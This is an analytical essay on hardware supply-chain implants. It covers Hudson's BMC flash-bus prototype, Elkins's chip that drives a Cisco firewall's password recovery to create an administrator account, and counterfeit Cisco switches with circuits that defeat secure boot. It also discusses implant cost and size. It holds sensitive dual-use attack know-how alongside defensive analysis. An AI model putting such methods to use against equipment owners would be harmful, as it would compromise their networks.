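Hudson himself made the large correction to the hardware figure. In the write-up of *Modchips of the State* he calls the implant "very, very, very flaky" and says he knew just enough about electronics to "make it work a few times". He does not report how many times he tried, so even the corrected figure is rough. If he had seen, say, three successes in 240 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 30.

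He does not explain the failures either. Weak power or a distorted signal cannot account for the emulated attack failing a third or half of the time, because QEMU imitates what chips do with data but not the voltages on the wires between them. Something in the attack's logic or timing must also have gone wrong.

The much lower rate on hardware suggests additional electrical trouble, and the design has an obvious weakness in its timing. The implant estimates the clock from changes between 0 and 1 on the line, but the blank space where it inserts its record is an unbroken run of ones. To insert 100 bytes, it has to time 800 bits using only its earlier estimate. If that estimate is off by one part in 1,600, the implant will be half a bit out by the end, and its zeros will begin to land in the wrong places. It is not known whether this caused the prototype to fail.

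### How much the flakiness matters

The success rate hardly matters for Supermicro's claim about complete board knowledge. Hudson needed the public datasheet for a common flash chip, the firmware and access to one wire. If the device worked even a few times, he knew enough about the board to build it, and better electronics would not require more of Supermicro's secrets. Someone defending the letter could reply that it ruled out only devices that communicate "effectively" with the BMC, and that one failing 79 times out of 80 does not, but that would be a weaker claim than the one the company made.

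In his talk *Modchips of the State*, Hudson presented the implant's unreliability as a partial advantage. A failed attempt does not usually crash the BMC, so the machine starts normally and nobody has a reason to investigate. He said this helps concealment because it is harder to tell which machines are affected. JFFS2's checksums may be part of the reason the BMC does not crash, since they let the kernel discard a damaged record and keep the old settings.

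He is right about anyone who tries to find the implant by watching how a server behaves. At the corrected rate, an investigator who restarted an affected machine ten times would have only about a 12% chance of seeing the attack work at least once. But the concealment comes from failing harmlessly, and an implant does not have to fail often to get that benefit. An attacker could keep a reliable device inactive until a chosen moment, which would hide it just as well and give the attacker control over when it acts, something Hudson's prototype does not offer.

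A success rate of 1 in 80 is too low for any attacker, but it is a much bigger problem for one who has intercepted a single server than for one who has implanted many. If 10,000 servers contained the implant, about 125 would run the attacker's code each time the whole group started up. With one server, the attacker would have to wait for 56 starts to have a better than even chance of a single success, and in a data center, months may pass before anyone cuts the mains power and the BMC has to start again. At the 1 in 8 that Hudson first reported, six starts would be enough.

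The implant might need to succeed only once, because code running on the BMC could save a copy of itself in the settings area of the flash chip. But the kind of audit that Wood described could find that copy. An attacker who wants to keep the chip's contents clean needs the implant to work at every start.

Hudson thought that improving the reliability was "a simple matter of engineering". The security researcher Dave Aitel was inclined to agree that others could do better. In a January 2019 mailing-list post about *Modchips of the State*, he half-jokingly proposed a general rule that if an attack is possible, a state-level attacker or a teenager is already doing it. That rule does not address how hard it would be to make this particular design dependable, a question raised by the 1 in 80 figure.

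Later work gives only a partial answer, because it drops Hudson's main constraint. His next project, *spispy* (2019), is a flash emulator, a device that answers a computer's requests in place of its flash chip. It connects to the clock, chip select and both data lines, so it can detect exactly when the computer is reading and from which address. On a 20 MHz bus, the emulator had to produce each answer within about 25 nanoseconds, but its memory needed about 50. Hudson and his collaborators solved this by starting to fetch the data before the full address had arrived. The emulator booted many laptops and desktops and a few servers, though in 2019 it did not yet support some of the commands that a BMC used. A more recent emulator, which OSFC's *NORbert* presents as an improvement on spispy, can exploit check-to-use gaps automatically.

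*Hello Again* (2026), a paper on guessing the PINs that protect Windows logins, also describes an attack using this fuller kind of interposer, placed between a flash chip and the controller that reads it. The interposer uses an inexpensive hobbyist microcontroller board that can watch the traffic, take the flash chip's place when a chosen command arrives, and send whatever ones and zeros the researchers want, without the restrictions that limited Hudson to the blank part of the settings area. However, the researchers had to remove the flash chip from the target and put their own circuit board in between, which is much more conspicuous than replacing one resistor.

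These devices show that altering flash data in transit can work well when an attacker has access to the whole bus, but not that an implant confined to the data-out line, and powered by it, could be made equally dependable. Hudson did not think an attacker would need to find out, because he had found a much easier way into the BMC on another manufacturer's server, through its serial console.

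## Elkins's implant on a firewall's serial port

Hudson came across the easier route when he let the Supermicro firmware finish starting in the emulator. *Modchips of the State* describes how the BMC's serial console then prompted him to press Enter. Doing so opened a root shell, a command line with unrestricted control of the BMC, without a password. Hudson had not located the console's pins on a real Supermicro board, but he did locate them on a server board from another large manufacturer and found the same unprotected shell there.

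An implant on such a console would avoid the timing and power problems of Hudson's flash-line device and would not need blank flash. Signatures on the bootloader and kernel would not stop it either, because the BMC would be running its genuine software and carrying out typed commands. Hudson did not build one, but in 2019 Monta Elkins built a console implant for a firewall.

### From start-up to an administrator account

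Elkins, "hacker-in-chief" at the security firm FoxGuard, targeted a Cisco ASA 5505, a small firewall that filters traffic between a private network and the internet. According to Mayersen, in *Hobbyists can plant hidden spy chips on motherboards for $200*, Elkins picked this model because it was the cheapest on eBay. For the implant, he chose an ATtiny85, a simple processor with its own memory in one package, because it was the fastest to program. He took the chip from a hobbyist circuit board. The chip and his tools together cost roughly $200.

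The attack relies on password recovery through the serial console, a feature that customers need. Technicians use the console to repair devices that have stopped responding over the network, and a common repair is to replace a lost password. The maker therefore has to provide a way in for someone who does not have the password. Cisco's equipment starts with a small program called the ROM monitor, which prepares the hardware and loads the main software. Schneier (2015), in *Nasty Cisco Attack*, includes password recovery among the jobs that administrators do with the ROM monitor on devices running IOS, the operating system of Cisco's routers. ASA firewalls also have a ROM monitor, according to Cisco's *ASA Integrity Assurance*. A recovery procedure of this kind requires the person to be standing at the equipment instead of knowing the password.

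Elkins's implant sits inside the firewall's case. According to Sophos News' *Soldering spy chips inside firewalls is now a cheap hack, shows researcher*, the implant triggers the password-recovery feature when the firewall starts up, by sending the serial port the text that an administrator with a laptop would type. It then creates a new administrator account, which gives it access to the firewall's settings.

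Elkins's abstract for the 2021 RSA Conference, *Demo of a Nation-State-Style Chipping Attack on Cisco Firewalls*, adds two steps. The implant opens a port to the internet, and the firewall signals that it is ready by sending the attacker a ping, a short test message normally used to check a connection. The attacker then logs in remotely with the new account and can work like any other administrator, while the implant does nothing more until the next start-up.

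Each step of the attack uses a function that Cisco provided, so the attack doesn't require a programming error in the firewall. It also doesn't change the firewall's software.

With an administrator account, an attacker could switch off security features or read logs of the devices connected to the firewall. Elkins said that the same approach could give full control of the system, but Mayersen reports that Elkins did not take his proof of concept that far. Mayersen and Sophos News both relied on the same earlier magazine article for their accounts of the 2019 version, so they do not confirm each other. Neither reports how many times Elkins tried the attack or how often it worked, whereas Hudson said more about his failures.

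Elkins has spoken on the subject for years. DEF CON's *Nation-State Supply Chain Attacks for Dummies and You* is the listing for his 2019 session in the industrial control systems area of DEF CON 27, a hacker conference. The press coverage that October preceded a session at CS3STHLM, a Swedish summit on industrial security. The RSA demonstration followed in 2021. Elkins (2025) later shared a recording of his talk at S4x25, another industrial security conference, under the title "Supply Chain Chipping Attacks: When Should I Worry?"

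### What the chip adds

Anyone who can open a firewall to solder in a chip can also plug a laptop into its serial port and create an account by hand, which takes minutes and leaves no hardware behind. The implant is worth the extra trouble only if it does something the attacker could not do with a laptop in a single visit.

Elkins wrote in the RSA abstract that "the attack will always reappear" even if the owner reconfigures the firewall, patches it or re-images it (replaces its software with a fresh copy). None of those measures changes the implant's own memory, which holds its instructions, so it repeats the same steps at the next start-up. This persistence would matter most after interdiction, when an intruder has tampered with the firewall during shipping. A buyer normally configures a new firewall from scratch, which would probably delete an account the intruder had added, but the implant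 would put it back.

Attackers can also keep their access to a firewall without adding hardware, but the owner then has a better chance of removing it. Cisco (2025) describes a campaign in which intruders broke into several ASA 5500-X firewalls over the internet and altered the ROM monitor so that their access survived restarts and software upgrades. Cisco released software that checks the ROM monitor on affected models without secure boot and removes the alteration, and it advised customers to reset the firewalls and replace every password, certificate and key. These steps would protect a firewall containing Elkins's implant only until the next restart.

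"Always" is still too strong, because the implant can only repeat an exchange that its maker prepared for, and a software update that changed the recovery procedure might defeat it. Such an update was never very likely on the 5505. Cisco stopped taking orders for the model in August 2017 and set August 2022 as the end of support (Cisco, 2017), and an unsupported product does not get new recovery procedures. An update would be a greater risk to the attacker on a firewall that Cisco still maintained. Sophos News also mentions disabling the serial port or removing the chip as ways to stop the attack.

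The persistence could also reveal the implant. If an unknown account reappears after the owner wipes the firewall and reinstalls its software from a trusted copy, the owner has good reason to suspect something outside that software. The cause might be an altered ROM monitor rather than a chip, but either possibility would justify opening the case.

### Why the console is easier than the flash line

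Elkins's implant sends ordinary input to an interface that the maker built to accept it. This makes almost every part of the attack easier than it is with Hudson's implant, which changes data on its way from one chip to another.

The timing requirements for an implant on a serial console are far looser than those Hudson's implant faced. Serial consoles commonly run at 9,600 bits per second, so one bit lasts about 104 microseconds, some 2,000 times as long as on a 20 MHz flash bus. A console sends its text one character at a time, usually as ten bits, and the receiver restarts its timing at the beginning of each character, so errors don't build up from one character to the next. The sender's clock can be wrong by a few percent before the receiver misreads a character, and a cheap hobbyist chip is easily accurate enough.

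The attacker also needs to know less. A flash-line implant has to fit the firmware's layout, but a console implant only has to follow the prompts of a recovery procedure, which the maker explains to customers so that administrators can use it. Supermicro's argument about secret board designs is even weaker here, because Elkins could have learned most of what he needed from a manual and a second-hand firewall.

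Hudson's approach is better in one respect, which is concealment from someone examining the device's software and settings. His implant leaves the contents of the flash chip unchanged. Elkins's leaves a new account and an open port in the firewall's settings, where an administrator can see them. Cisco's guidance recommends several checks that might expose such changes:

- ASA firewalls generate a log message when someone changes the configuration, and they can send it to a separate server.
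- The firewall keeps a checksum of its current configuration, which should change only after an authorized edit.
- An unscheduled restart deserves an investigation.

These checks depend on the owner knowing the firewall's normal state. If the firewall arrived with the implant already installed, the owner has no earlier checksum to compare. The attack also begins during start-up, perhaps before the firewall has started sending logs anywhere. But an owner who configures the firewall, records the checksum and checks it again after a restart should notice the difference, unless the attacker uses the new account to hide it.

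Makers could secure the BMC console that Hudson found by requiring a password. The firewall's password recovery is harder to secure, because it exists to admit someone who doesn't have the password. But a maker can design the recovery procedure to erase the existing settings before it lets anyone in. A legitimate owner could restore them from a backup, while an implant would gain control of an empty firewall, and the owner would soon notice that it had stopped doing its job. Sophos News thought that stopping this kind of implant would take a form of hardware authentication that nobody had yet invented, which seems too pessimistic for attacks through password recovery.

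### Secure boot and attestation on the ASA 5505

The 5505 did not have secure boot. Cisco's *Trust Anchor Technologies Image Signing & Secure Boot Implementation Report* (2015) lists the products that supported it while the 5505 was still on sale, and the only ASA models on the list are the 5506-X, 5508-X and 5516. The 5505 is also not among the products the report lists as accepting signed software without secure boot.

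There is no sign that the firewall had attestation either. The methods in *ASA Integrity Assurance* are largely manual. An administrator can hash the firewall's software file and compare the result with the value Cisco publishes, or force the firewall to crash and examine a copy of its memory. Cisco recommends calculating the hash on a separate computer, since a compromised firewall might report a false hash. An attestation report would address that problem, but the guidance describes none for ASA firewalls.

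Secure boot and signed software would probably not have stopped the attack. On ASA models with secure boot, dedicated hardware checks the signatures on the ROM monitor and the main software at every start. Elkins's implant alters neither, so both should pass. Cisco warns that these protections do not prevent unauthorized access through compromised credentials, and an account that an intruder creates through password recovery causes much the same trouble as a stolen one. This is an inference from how the attack works. The 2019 coverage concerns only the 5505, and the RSA abstract mentions only "a Cisco firewall", so a newer model with a stricter recovery procedure might resist the attack.

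Cisco also warns in its guidance that an attacker with administrative, remote or local access to any vendor's device can do dangerous or disruptive things with it. The company expects administrators to guard against this by keeping tight control of new or refurbished equipment once it arrives. This is reasonable for a firewall in a locked room. It does little for a buyer whose firewall someone opened in transit, because the intruder had physical access first and the implant keeps using that access after the intruder has gone.

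### An old firewall with no management controller

Elkins chose a discontinued product for its price, and his result is not direct evidence about current equipment. But Skoglund (2019), in *Attacks on firewalls*, a message to a US working group on voting-system security, wrote that 11 states and the District of Columbia still used the 5505 to transfer election-night results. Voting machines sent the results over cellular modems, and the firewall was the only barrier between the public internet and the private network containing the election management system. Skoglund thought that a firewall altered in the way Elkins demonstrated would give a remote attacker direct access to that system and indirect access to the voting machines.

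He also wrote that nobody would need a supply-chain attack to get in, because officials often left these firewalls connected to the internet for long periods without fixing well-known, critical vulnerabilities. His message supports Elkins's choice of target more than the choice of method, since attackers could break into such a firewall without physical access.

The demonstration applies only partly to servers, because the 5505 has no BMC and Elkins did not touch a flash bus. It is closer to the console attack that Hudson identified but did not try than to his flash-line attack, and it does not make the flash-line attack look more reliable. Hudson found a BMC console that gave full control without a password, and Elkins showed that a hobbyist's chip could operate a firewall's console by itself. Neither man demonstrated the two together, but combining them looks straightforward, and the BMC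 might even be the easier target because its console does not require a recovery procedure.

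## Added circuits found in counterfeit Cisco switches

Hudson and Elkins added components to their own equipment to find out what was possible. In fall 2019, an IT company found that someone had done much the same to network switches it had bought and was using. The switches were counterfeits of Cisco's Catalyst 2960-X model. The company called in F-Secure, a Finnish security firm whose corporate business was later renamed WithSecure. *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020) describes what the firm's hardware team found.

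### How the fakes came to light

The switches stopped passing traffic after the company updated their software. They still responded on the serial console, where they displayed a warning that Cisco might not have made them. Restoring the earlier software did not help. While negotiating replacements with the vendor, the company learned that the switches were counterfeit. Its security chief wanted to know whether anyone had used them to get into the network.

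The warning alone would have been weak evidence, because genuine switches can apparently show similar errors. A May 2020 entry in Cisco's list of notices for the 2960X is headed "Might Display Error on HW Authenticity" and recommends a software upgrade. F-Secure got better evidence by comparing two of the suspect switches, Counterfeit A and Counterfeit B, with a switch that came from an authorized distributor and that Cisco confirmed was genuine. Counterfeit A still ran its old software and worked, but the update had already disabled Counterfeit B.

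From the outside, the fakes differed only in details such as whiter, slightly misaligned port numbers. The team recorded the start-up messages from the serial console and copied the main software from Counterfeit A. The copy's hash matched Cisco's official file. Cisco's software checks whether it is running on genuine hardware and should have rejected the switch, so something had to be changing the software after it loaded.

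The team then removed the main flash chip from each switch, copied its contents and compared the bootloaders with Cisco's official versions. Someone had modified one of the bootloaders in Counterfeit A, which secure boot should have detected. When the team swapped flash chips between a counterfeit and the genuine switch, secure boot stopped the genuine switch from starting, but the counterfeit started its bootloaders normally, so something in the counterfeit's hardware had to be defeating secure boot.

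### How the added circuit beat the boot check

Counterfeit A contained a tiny circuit board that the genuine switch lacked. The board sat under a blob of resin and carried a chip with its markings erased. It was connected to a small memory chip that holds the software for a security coprocessor, a separate processor that starts first and checks signatures for the rest of the switch.

The coprocessor reads its software from that memory chip twice, once to check it and once to run it. Janushkevich recorded the data during start-up and found that the two readings differed. The added circuit let the genuine software through for the check and altered it on the second reading. He calls the flaw a race condition, meaning that the result depends on the timing of events. It is an example of the check-to-use gap that Wood described in 2018, exploited here in a product on sale.

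Defeating this first check was only a means to an end. The counterfeiter wanted Cisco's software to accept hardware that Cisco had not approved, which meant getting past four checks in a row:

| Item checked | Checked by | What happened in Counterfeit A |
|---|---|---|
| The coprocessor's software | Code built into the coprocessor | The added circuit altered the software after the check |
| The bootloader | The coprocessor | The altered software accepted a modified bootloader |
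| Cisco's main software | The bootloader, using the coprocessor | The genuine file passed, then the modified bootloader altered the copy in memory |
| The switch's hardware | Cisco's main software | The altered copy accepted the hardware as genuine |

The counterfeiters' code made few changes to the main software, and most of them forced a check to pass. The counterfeiters had hidden this code under several layers of scrambling. One layer used a key derived from the switch's serial number, and the investigators had to find another key by trial and error.

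This arrangement explains why the update caused the failure. It replaced the modified bootloader with Cisco's own, which loaded the main software without altering it, and that software rejected the hardware. Reinstalling the old main software did not restore the modified bootloader. The added circuit remained after the update, as Markettos had expected of implants, but it could not work alone because the attack also needed the modified bootloader, which was stored in flash memory that an ordinary update overwrites.

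The counterfeiters had an easier electrical problem than Hudson. Their circuit drew power from the board and had access to the clock as well as the data. The memory chip was also slow, with bytes about 85 microseconds apart in Janushkevich's recording, compared with 0.4 microseconds on a 20 MHz flash bus. He gives no failure rate, but nobody could sell a switch that started properly only once in 80 attempts. Counterfeit A is therefore good evidence that a small added circuit with power and full access to the bus can work reliably outside a laboratory.

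### The redesigned board

Counterfeit B had no add-on. It had an unidentified chip where the other switches had the small memory chip. This chip was in a different package, and its markings had been removed by laser. Someone had changed the circuit board's design to fit it.

Janushkevich concluded from indirect evidence that this chip combined the memory with the function of Counterfeit A's added circuit. The chip's connections appeared to match those of the chip on the add-on, and the main flash chips of both counterfeits contained similar random-looking data where the genuine switch had blank space. But the data that the unidentified chip sent to the processor seemed to be encrypted, and the team could not analyze it further. In the recording, the processor also reads that data once, rather than twice as in Counterfeit A, so Counterfeit B may have bypassed the boot check in a different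 way.

Redesigning, manufacturing and testing a board costs far more than attaching a part to an existing one. Janushkevich thought the people behind Counterfeit B had either obtained Cisco's confidential design files or gone to great trouble to reconstruct them from genuine boards. Supermicro has argued that an outsider would not know enough about a board to add a working part. Cisco's boards are different, but the counterfeiters seem to have overcome the same kind of secrecy in two ways, by attaching a circuit without changing the processor board and by acquiring or recreating the design.

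Counterfeit B also resembles what Bloomberg described more closely than Hudson's prototype does, because the board left the factory with the extra function already on it. But the counterfeiters presumably controlled that factory or were its customers, so they did not have to get a part past inspectors trying to keep it out, which was the hardest step in the alleged Supermicro operation.

### No backdoor

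F-Secure's client mainly wanted to know whether the switches gave anyone secret access to its network. Janushkevich concluded "with a reasonable level of confidence" that they did not.

There is strong evidence that Counterfeit A had no backdoor. The stored copy of its main software was identical to Cisco's, and the changes made in memory only bypassed authenticity and licensing checks. The coprocessor's software matched the genuine switch's except for changes that defeated the signature checks. The investigators examined each of the counterfeiters' code changes and found nothing that would let an outsider in.

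The evidence is weaker for Counterfeit B, because the team could not read what its unidentified chip supplied and the update had overwritten one of its bootloaders. Still, the team found nothing in it that suggested a backdoor, and the effort that went into making it has an ordinary explanation.

Janushkevich called the counterfeiters' motive "purely economic" in TechCentral.ie's *Counterfeit Cisco switches raise network security alarms* (2020). In the same article, Neil Anderson of World Wide Technology, which installs Cisco equipment, explained that the hardware accounts for a fairly small part of a switch's list price. Most of the value is in the software, which Cisco licenses to each unit by serial number. A circuit that makes the software run on unapproved hardware lets the counterfeiter charge for the software as well as the hardware.

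Janushkevich added that an attacker who wanted a backdoor would use almost the same method. This is true of the boot check, since a bootloader that can alter the main software in memory could add spying code as easily as it removes a license check. The attacker would still have to write that code and get data out of the network undetected, and the counterfeiters had no reason to do either.

The counterfeiters left their customers less secure. An intruder who broke into one of these switches over the network could more easily install code that survived a restart, because the counterfeiters had undermined the check meant to prevent it. Help Net Security's *Investigation highlights the dangers of using counterfeit Cisco switches* quotes Andrea Barisani, F-Secure's head of hardware security, as warning that a company must take a modified device apart to tell how much harm it might do.

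### Whether the added part was an implant

The circuit in Counterfeit A meets the definition of an implant, and Janushkevich also calls it one. Someone added it after the board was made, without the buyer's knowledge, and it made the switch accept a modified bootloader that it would otherwise have rejected.

Counterfeit A is still an odd example of an implant, because the counterfeiter added a part to a fake so that it would work as the buyer expected, whereas Hudson and Elkins each added one to genuine equipment to make it work against its owner. Counterfeit B does not meet the definition, because its unidentified chip was part of the board's original design. It is a counterfeit with a hidden function, although that function was probably the same as Counterfeit A's.

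The counterfeit switches show that added circuits have been used outside the laboratory. Someone made parts that defeated a boot check and sold them inside working switches, and a company ran those switches in its network without noticing until an update broke them. This was not espionage, and nobody tampered with a genuine product on its way to a chosen customer.

The added circuits may be older than the main demonstrations. In a comment under ServeTheHome's *Fake Cisco Switches in the Supply Chain Uncovered*, a reader reported finding exactly the same added chip in some suspicious switches that an employer had bought on eBay about four years earlier. A comment under Hackaday's *Counterfeit Cisco Hardware Bypasses Security Checks With Modchips* (2023) links to the same discussion on Reddit and dates it to early 2016. This account is only an anecdote, since nobody appears to have examined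 those switches as F-Secure examined its two. If it is right, counterfeiters were selling switches with such circuits more than two years before Hudson's talk.

### Cisco's response and the Aksoy case

Cisco said in July 2020 that it was investigating the findings "with priority" and would tell customers about anything they needed to act on, according to SecurityWeek's *Cisco Investigating Report of Vulnerability Found in Counterfeit Switches*. F-Secure later confirmed to SecurityWeek that genuine switches had the same flaw. The flaw is in the coprocessor's read-only code, which a software update normally can't change. Switches already in use therefore probably still have it.

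Cisco (2022) later urged owners of 2960X switches to install a software release that lets them verify a switch's identity. The administrator sends the switch a random number, and the switch signs it and returns certificates that state its model and serial number. The administrator then checks the certificates against Cisco's published ones and the serial number against the one the switch reports. This is a good way to expose a fake that lacks a genuine identity, but it would not reveal a circuit added to a genuine switch, because the switch's identity would still be genuine. Cisco's notice did not mention the boot flaw F-Secure had found.

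Installing the update can reveal counterfeits like these, because it can erase the modified bootloader they depend on. F-Secure also advised customers to run the latest software and to buy only from authorized resellers.

A much larger case involved Onur Aksoy, who ran at least 19 companies that imported counterfeit Cisco equipment from China and Hong Kong and sold it in the United States and elsewhere. A federal judge sentenced him to 78 months in prison on May 1, 2024. According to the Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024), his suppliers typically modified older, cheaper Cisco models, some of them discarded, to look like new and more expensive ones. They often added components to bypass Cisco's license checks and hardware authentication, which was also the purpose of the circuit in Counterfeit A. The department did not link Aksoy to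 the switches that F-Secure examined.

Aksoy's companies sold tens of thousands of devices and took in more than $100 million. Investigators found some of them in hospitals, schools and classified military systems, including platforms that supported F-15 and F-22 fighter jets. The Justice Department did not say how many contained added components. It said that devices failed or malfunctioned, sometimes costing a customer tens of thousands of dollars, but did not allege that any spied on users.

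After Aksoy was indicted in 2022, the Department of Energy's *Fraudulent Networking Equipment* (2022) recommended that the department's sites search their purchasing records for equipment from his companies. The other warning signs it listed were unauthorized sellers, unusually low prices, false serial numbers, and devices that Cisco's support service would not register. A site could check for all of these without opening a switch, but these checks would not reveal an added circuit.

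## How cheap and how small an implant can be

The makers of the counterfeit switches could spread the cost of custom parts over every unit they sold, while Elkins worked on a hobbyist's budget. *Planting Tiny Spy Chips in Hardware Can Cost as Little as $200* (2019), the magazine article that made his implant widely known, also discussed Hudson's work under the heading "A Speck of Dust". The $200 covers only part of the cost of such an attack, and the heading refers to a chip that nobody is known to have made.

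### Five kinds of cost

Someone who adds a component to another person's equipment may have to pay for five things:

- the parts that stay in the target
- tools, which the attacker keeps and can use again
- engineering time, to find a weakness, write the code and get the device working
- physical access to the target
- custom manufacture, if the attack needs a chip, package or circuit board that nobody sells

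The attacker pays for parts and access again with each target, but for the other three mostly once. For an attacker who alters n identical devices,

cost per device = parts + access + (tools + engineering + custom manufacture) / n.

Elkins's figures cover tools and parts. He spent $150 on a hot-air soldering tool, $40 on a microscope and $2 on a chip. Schneier on Security's *Adding a Hardware Backdoor to a Networked Computer* (2019) quotes these prices from the magazine. According to Mayersen, Elkins bought a whole Digispark, a small hobbyist circuit board, for the $2 and took the chip from it. The total was $192, of which the part left in the firewall accounted for $2, or about 1%. If he altered 100 firewalls with the same tools, each would cost $3.90, made up of $2 for parts and $1.90 for its share of the tools.

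The $192 does not include the firewall Elkins practiced on, the computer he used to program the chip, or his time, which was probably worth more than everything he bought. The press accounts don't mention how long the work took, but at $100 an hour, two eight-hour days would cost $1,600, over eight times the $192. Elkins told the magazine that his attack should work on any Cisco firewall with the same sort of password recovery. If he is right, an attacker could reuse most of that work on other models.

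### What other price tags cover

FitzPatrick's price of a few dollars per implant was the cost of the parts. The microcontroller in his debug-port implant came on hobbyist boards that sold for under $5. His wireless implant for industrial controllers combined a $2 board with a $1 radio, so the wire and solder were a significant share of the total cost. SLOTSCREAMER, the card that rewrote a router's memory, was cheaper than earlier devices because it used a $15 mass-produced chip instead of a $75 FPGA.

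He also concluded that anyone with basic electronics skills could build such implants and that inserting one takes seconds. The second claim fits the devices that plug into a socket but not the wireless implant, for which he had to take the controller apart and solder or crimp wires to one of its boards.

More recent work has made it cheaper to attack a much faster connection, the bus between a server's processor and its main memory. The targets are trusted execution environments (TEEs), processor features that encrypt a program's data in memory so that even the server's operator cannot read it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that both place an interposer between a memory module and its slot. Battering RAM extracts secrets by making several addresses point to the same memory location. TEE.fail records the encrypted traffic and infers secrets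 from repeated ciphertexts, which occur because the encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext.

Battering RAM's interposer changes what the server does, so it would count as an implant if someone left it in a customer's machine. TEE.fail's interposer is a probe because it only monitors the bus. Both are still useful for judging cost, because people had assumed that accessing memory buses required a well-equipped laboratory.

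The interposer for Battering RAM, an attack developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, costs less than €50, according to KU Leuven. SecurityWeek reports that an earlier attack, BadRAM, needed only $10 of equipment. Keysight (2025), a maker of test instruments, puts the cost of Battering RAM and WireTap, a similar attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue, at $50 to $1,000. Both work on DDR4, an older type of server memory. For the newer DDR5, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the setup described in *TEE.fail* for under $1,000. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They saved money by buying second-hand and using outdated logic analyzers (instruments that record digital signals), and they needed only tweezers and simple soldering irons to build the interposer.

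The flash-bus interposer in *Hello Again* used a microcontroller board that cost about $5, which the researchers chose partly to avoid paying for an FPGA.

| Device | Headline figure | What the money buys | What it leaves out, besides time and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| FitzPatrick's debug-port implant | Under $5 | A hobbyist board with a microcontroller | Tools |
| FitzPatrick's wireless implant | $3 | A microcontroller board and a radio | Tools, wire and solder |
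| SLOTSCREAMER | $15 | The main chip | The rest of the card and the computer that controlled it |
| Elkins's firewall implant | $192 | $190 of tools and a $2 chip | A firewall to practice on |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | A custom circuit board with its components | Tools and a server to practice on |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | An interposer, and perhaps the logic analyzer | A server to practice on |
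| *Hello Again* | About $5 | A microcontroller board | Two versions of a custom circuit board, their other chips and a logic analyzer |
| Hudson's custom chip (never built) | Tens of thousands of dollars | Chip fabrication | Testing, and possibly design |

The figures are hard to rank because they cover different things. Elkins's figure is 64 times FitzPatrick's for a wireless implant, but it includes more than parts. Counting only parts, Elkins's implant is a dollar cheaper. The TEE.fail figure is ambiguous because Chuang and colleagues apply it to both the interposer and the whole attack, while SecurityWeek applies it only to the interposer.

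The $1,000 equipment price in TEE.fail also leaves out the expertise and control of the server's software that the attack required. Intel's protections require at least eight memory modules, which with DDR5 means 16 channels, and the cheap setup could monitor only one. Chuang and colleagues therefore had to work out how the server distributes data among its modules. They then modified the operating system's kernel to put the data they wanted on the monitored channel, and forced the processor to send that data to memory instead of keeping it in its internal cache.

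Published designs reduce the cost of later implants because the builder can skip much of the design work. The TEE.fail researchers released the interposer's schematics, according to SecurityWeek, and *Hello Again* came with its firmware and attack scripts. The builder still needs physical access to the inside of the machine, which is why *TEE Anchor* describes guarded data centers as more resistant to memory interposers.

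Only Hudson's estimate includes the manufacture of a custom chip. He told the magazine that an attacker with the resources could have chips made for what would probably be tens of thousands of dollars. If the total were $30,000, an attacker would pay $30 per server to alter 1,000 servers, but the full amount to alter just one. An intelligence agency could afford that, but most hobbyists could not. Elkins, who used an ordinary chip, told the magazine that people should not dismiss his attack "because you think someone needs a chip fab to do it". Custom manufacture mainly makes an implant smaller and easier to disguise.

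### Sizes built and sizes imagined

Hudson wanted his implant to replace a standard resistor about 1.5 mm long and 0.8 mm wide, which covers 1.2 square millimeters. In *Modchips of the State* he describes his prototype only as "a little larger" than the resistor.

The magazine gives more specific sizes, but the wording is confusing. It describes the resistor as "1.2-millimeters-square", which normally means 1.2 mm on each side, although Hudson's figure is an area. It describes his FPGA as less than 2.5 mm square. The FPGA's area was therefore at most about twice the resistor's if that figure is also an area, or at most about five times if it is the length of a side.

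The measurement covers only the FPGA chip. According to the same article, Hudson had connected it to the server board with a mess of wires and alligator clips and had not tried to hide it. A photograph of the FPGA beside a resistor would therefore make the working prototype look smaller than it was.

Elkins's chip, which worked inside the firewall's case, was about 5 mm square, some 20 times the area of Hudson's resistor. That may be small enough in a case that owners rarely open. Mayersen reports that attaching the chip took no special rewiring and that Elkins could have hidden it under one of the metal covers that shield parts of the board from radio interference. Elkins left it visible so that he could point it out to audiences.

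Smaller chips were already on sale. Wood based his case for a concealable implant on microcontrollers that came in packages as small as 1.5 mm. A square package of that size would cover 2.25 square millimeters, a little under twice the area of the resistor. In Light Blue Touchpaper, Markettos estimated that the part in Bloomberg's illustration was a similar size, roughly 1 mm by 2 mm. He thought its packaging, disguised as a simple ceramic component, would have to be completely custom.

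Hudson went further and argued from the size of modern processors. A complete ARM Cortex-M0+, a simple 32-bit processor core, fits in the space of two transistors on the 6502, a popular 1970s processor. He said in his talk that around 100 such cores would fit in the area of the resistor. The magazine later reported his view that a custom implant could be as small as a hundredth of a square millimeter.

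These two statements appear to be the same estimate. Dividing 1.2 square millimeters by 100 gives 0.012, so the speck of dust is about the size of one bare processor core. A complete implant would also need memory to hold the attacker's script, circuits to recover the clock and switch the line, somewhere to store electrical charge, and contacts that a machine or a person could solder. Hudson allows for some of this in *Modchips of the State*, where he argues that the resistor's full 1.2 square millimeters has room for a processor, custom logic and some of the supporting components. This projection is more useful than the speck of dust, because a part that replaces the resistor has to span the same two solder points and would gain little from being smaller.

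He makes a good case that the logic would fit, but says much less about whether the implant would have enough power, or enough control over the data, to work reliably.

### What a smaller implant gives up

The number of contacts matters more than the size of the chip. One reader of Markettos's article, who had evidently designed circuits, pointed out that standard packages with six contacts, enough for the whole flash bus, come as small as 1.05 mm square. That is slightly less than the area of Hudson's resistor, but the resistor's place on the board has only two contacts. To reach the rest of the bus, an attacker has to add wires, which Wood expected a trained eye to notice, or redesign the board before the factory makes it.

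With only two contacts, Hudson's implant has to live on whatever energy passes along the data line, and a rough calculation suggests how little that is. The input of a chip draws almost no steady current, so current flows mainly when the voltage changes and the wiring has to charge up or discharge. Suppose that the line has a capacitance C of 10 picofarads, operates at a voltage V of 3.3 volts and carries 20 million random bits per second. A 0 will be followed by a 1 about a quarter of the time, which gives a frequency f of 5 million charges per second. The available power is then

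C × V² × f = 10⁻¹¹ × 3.3² × 5,000,000 ≈ 0.0005 watts,

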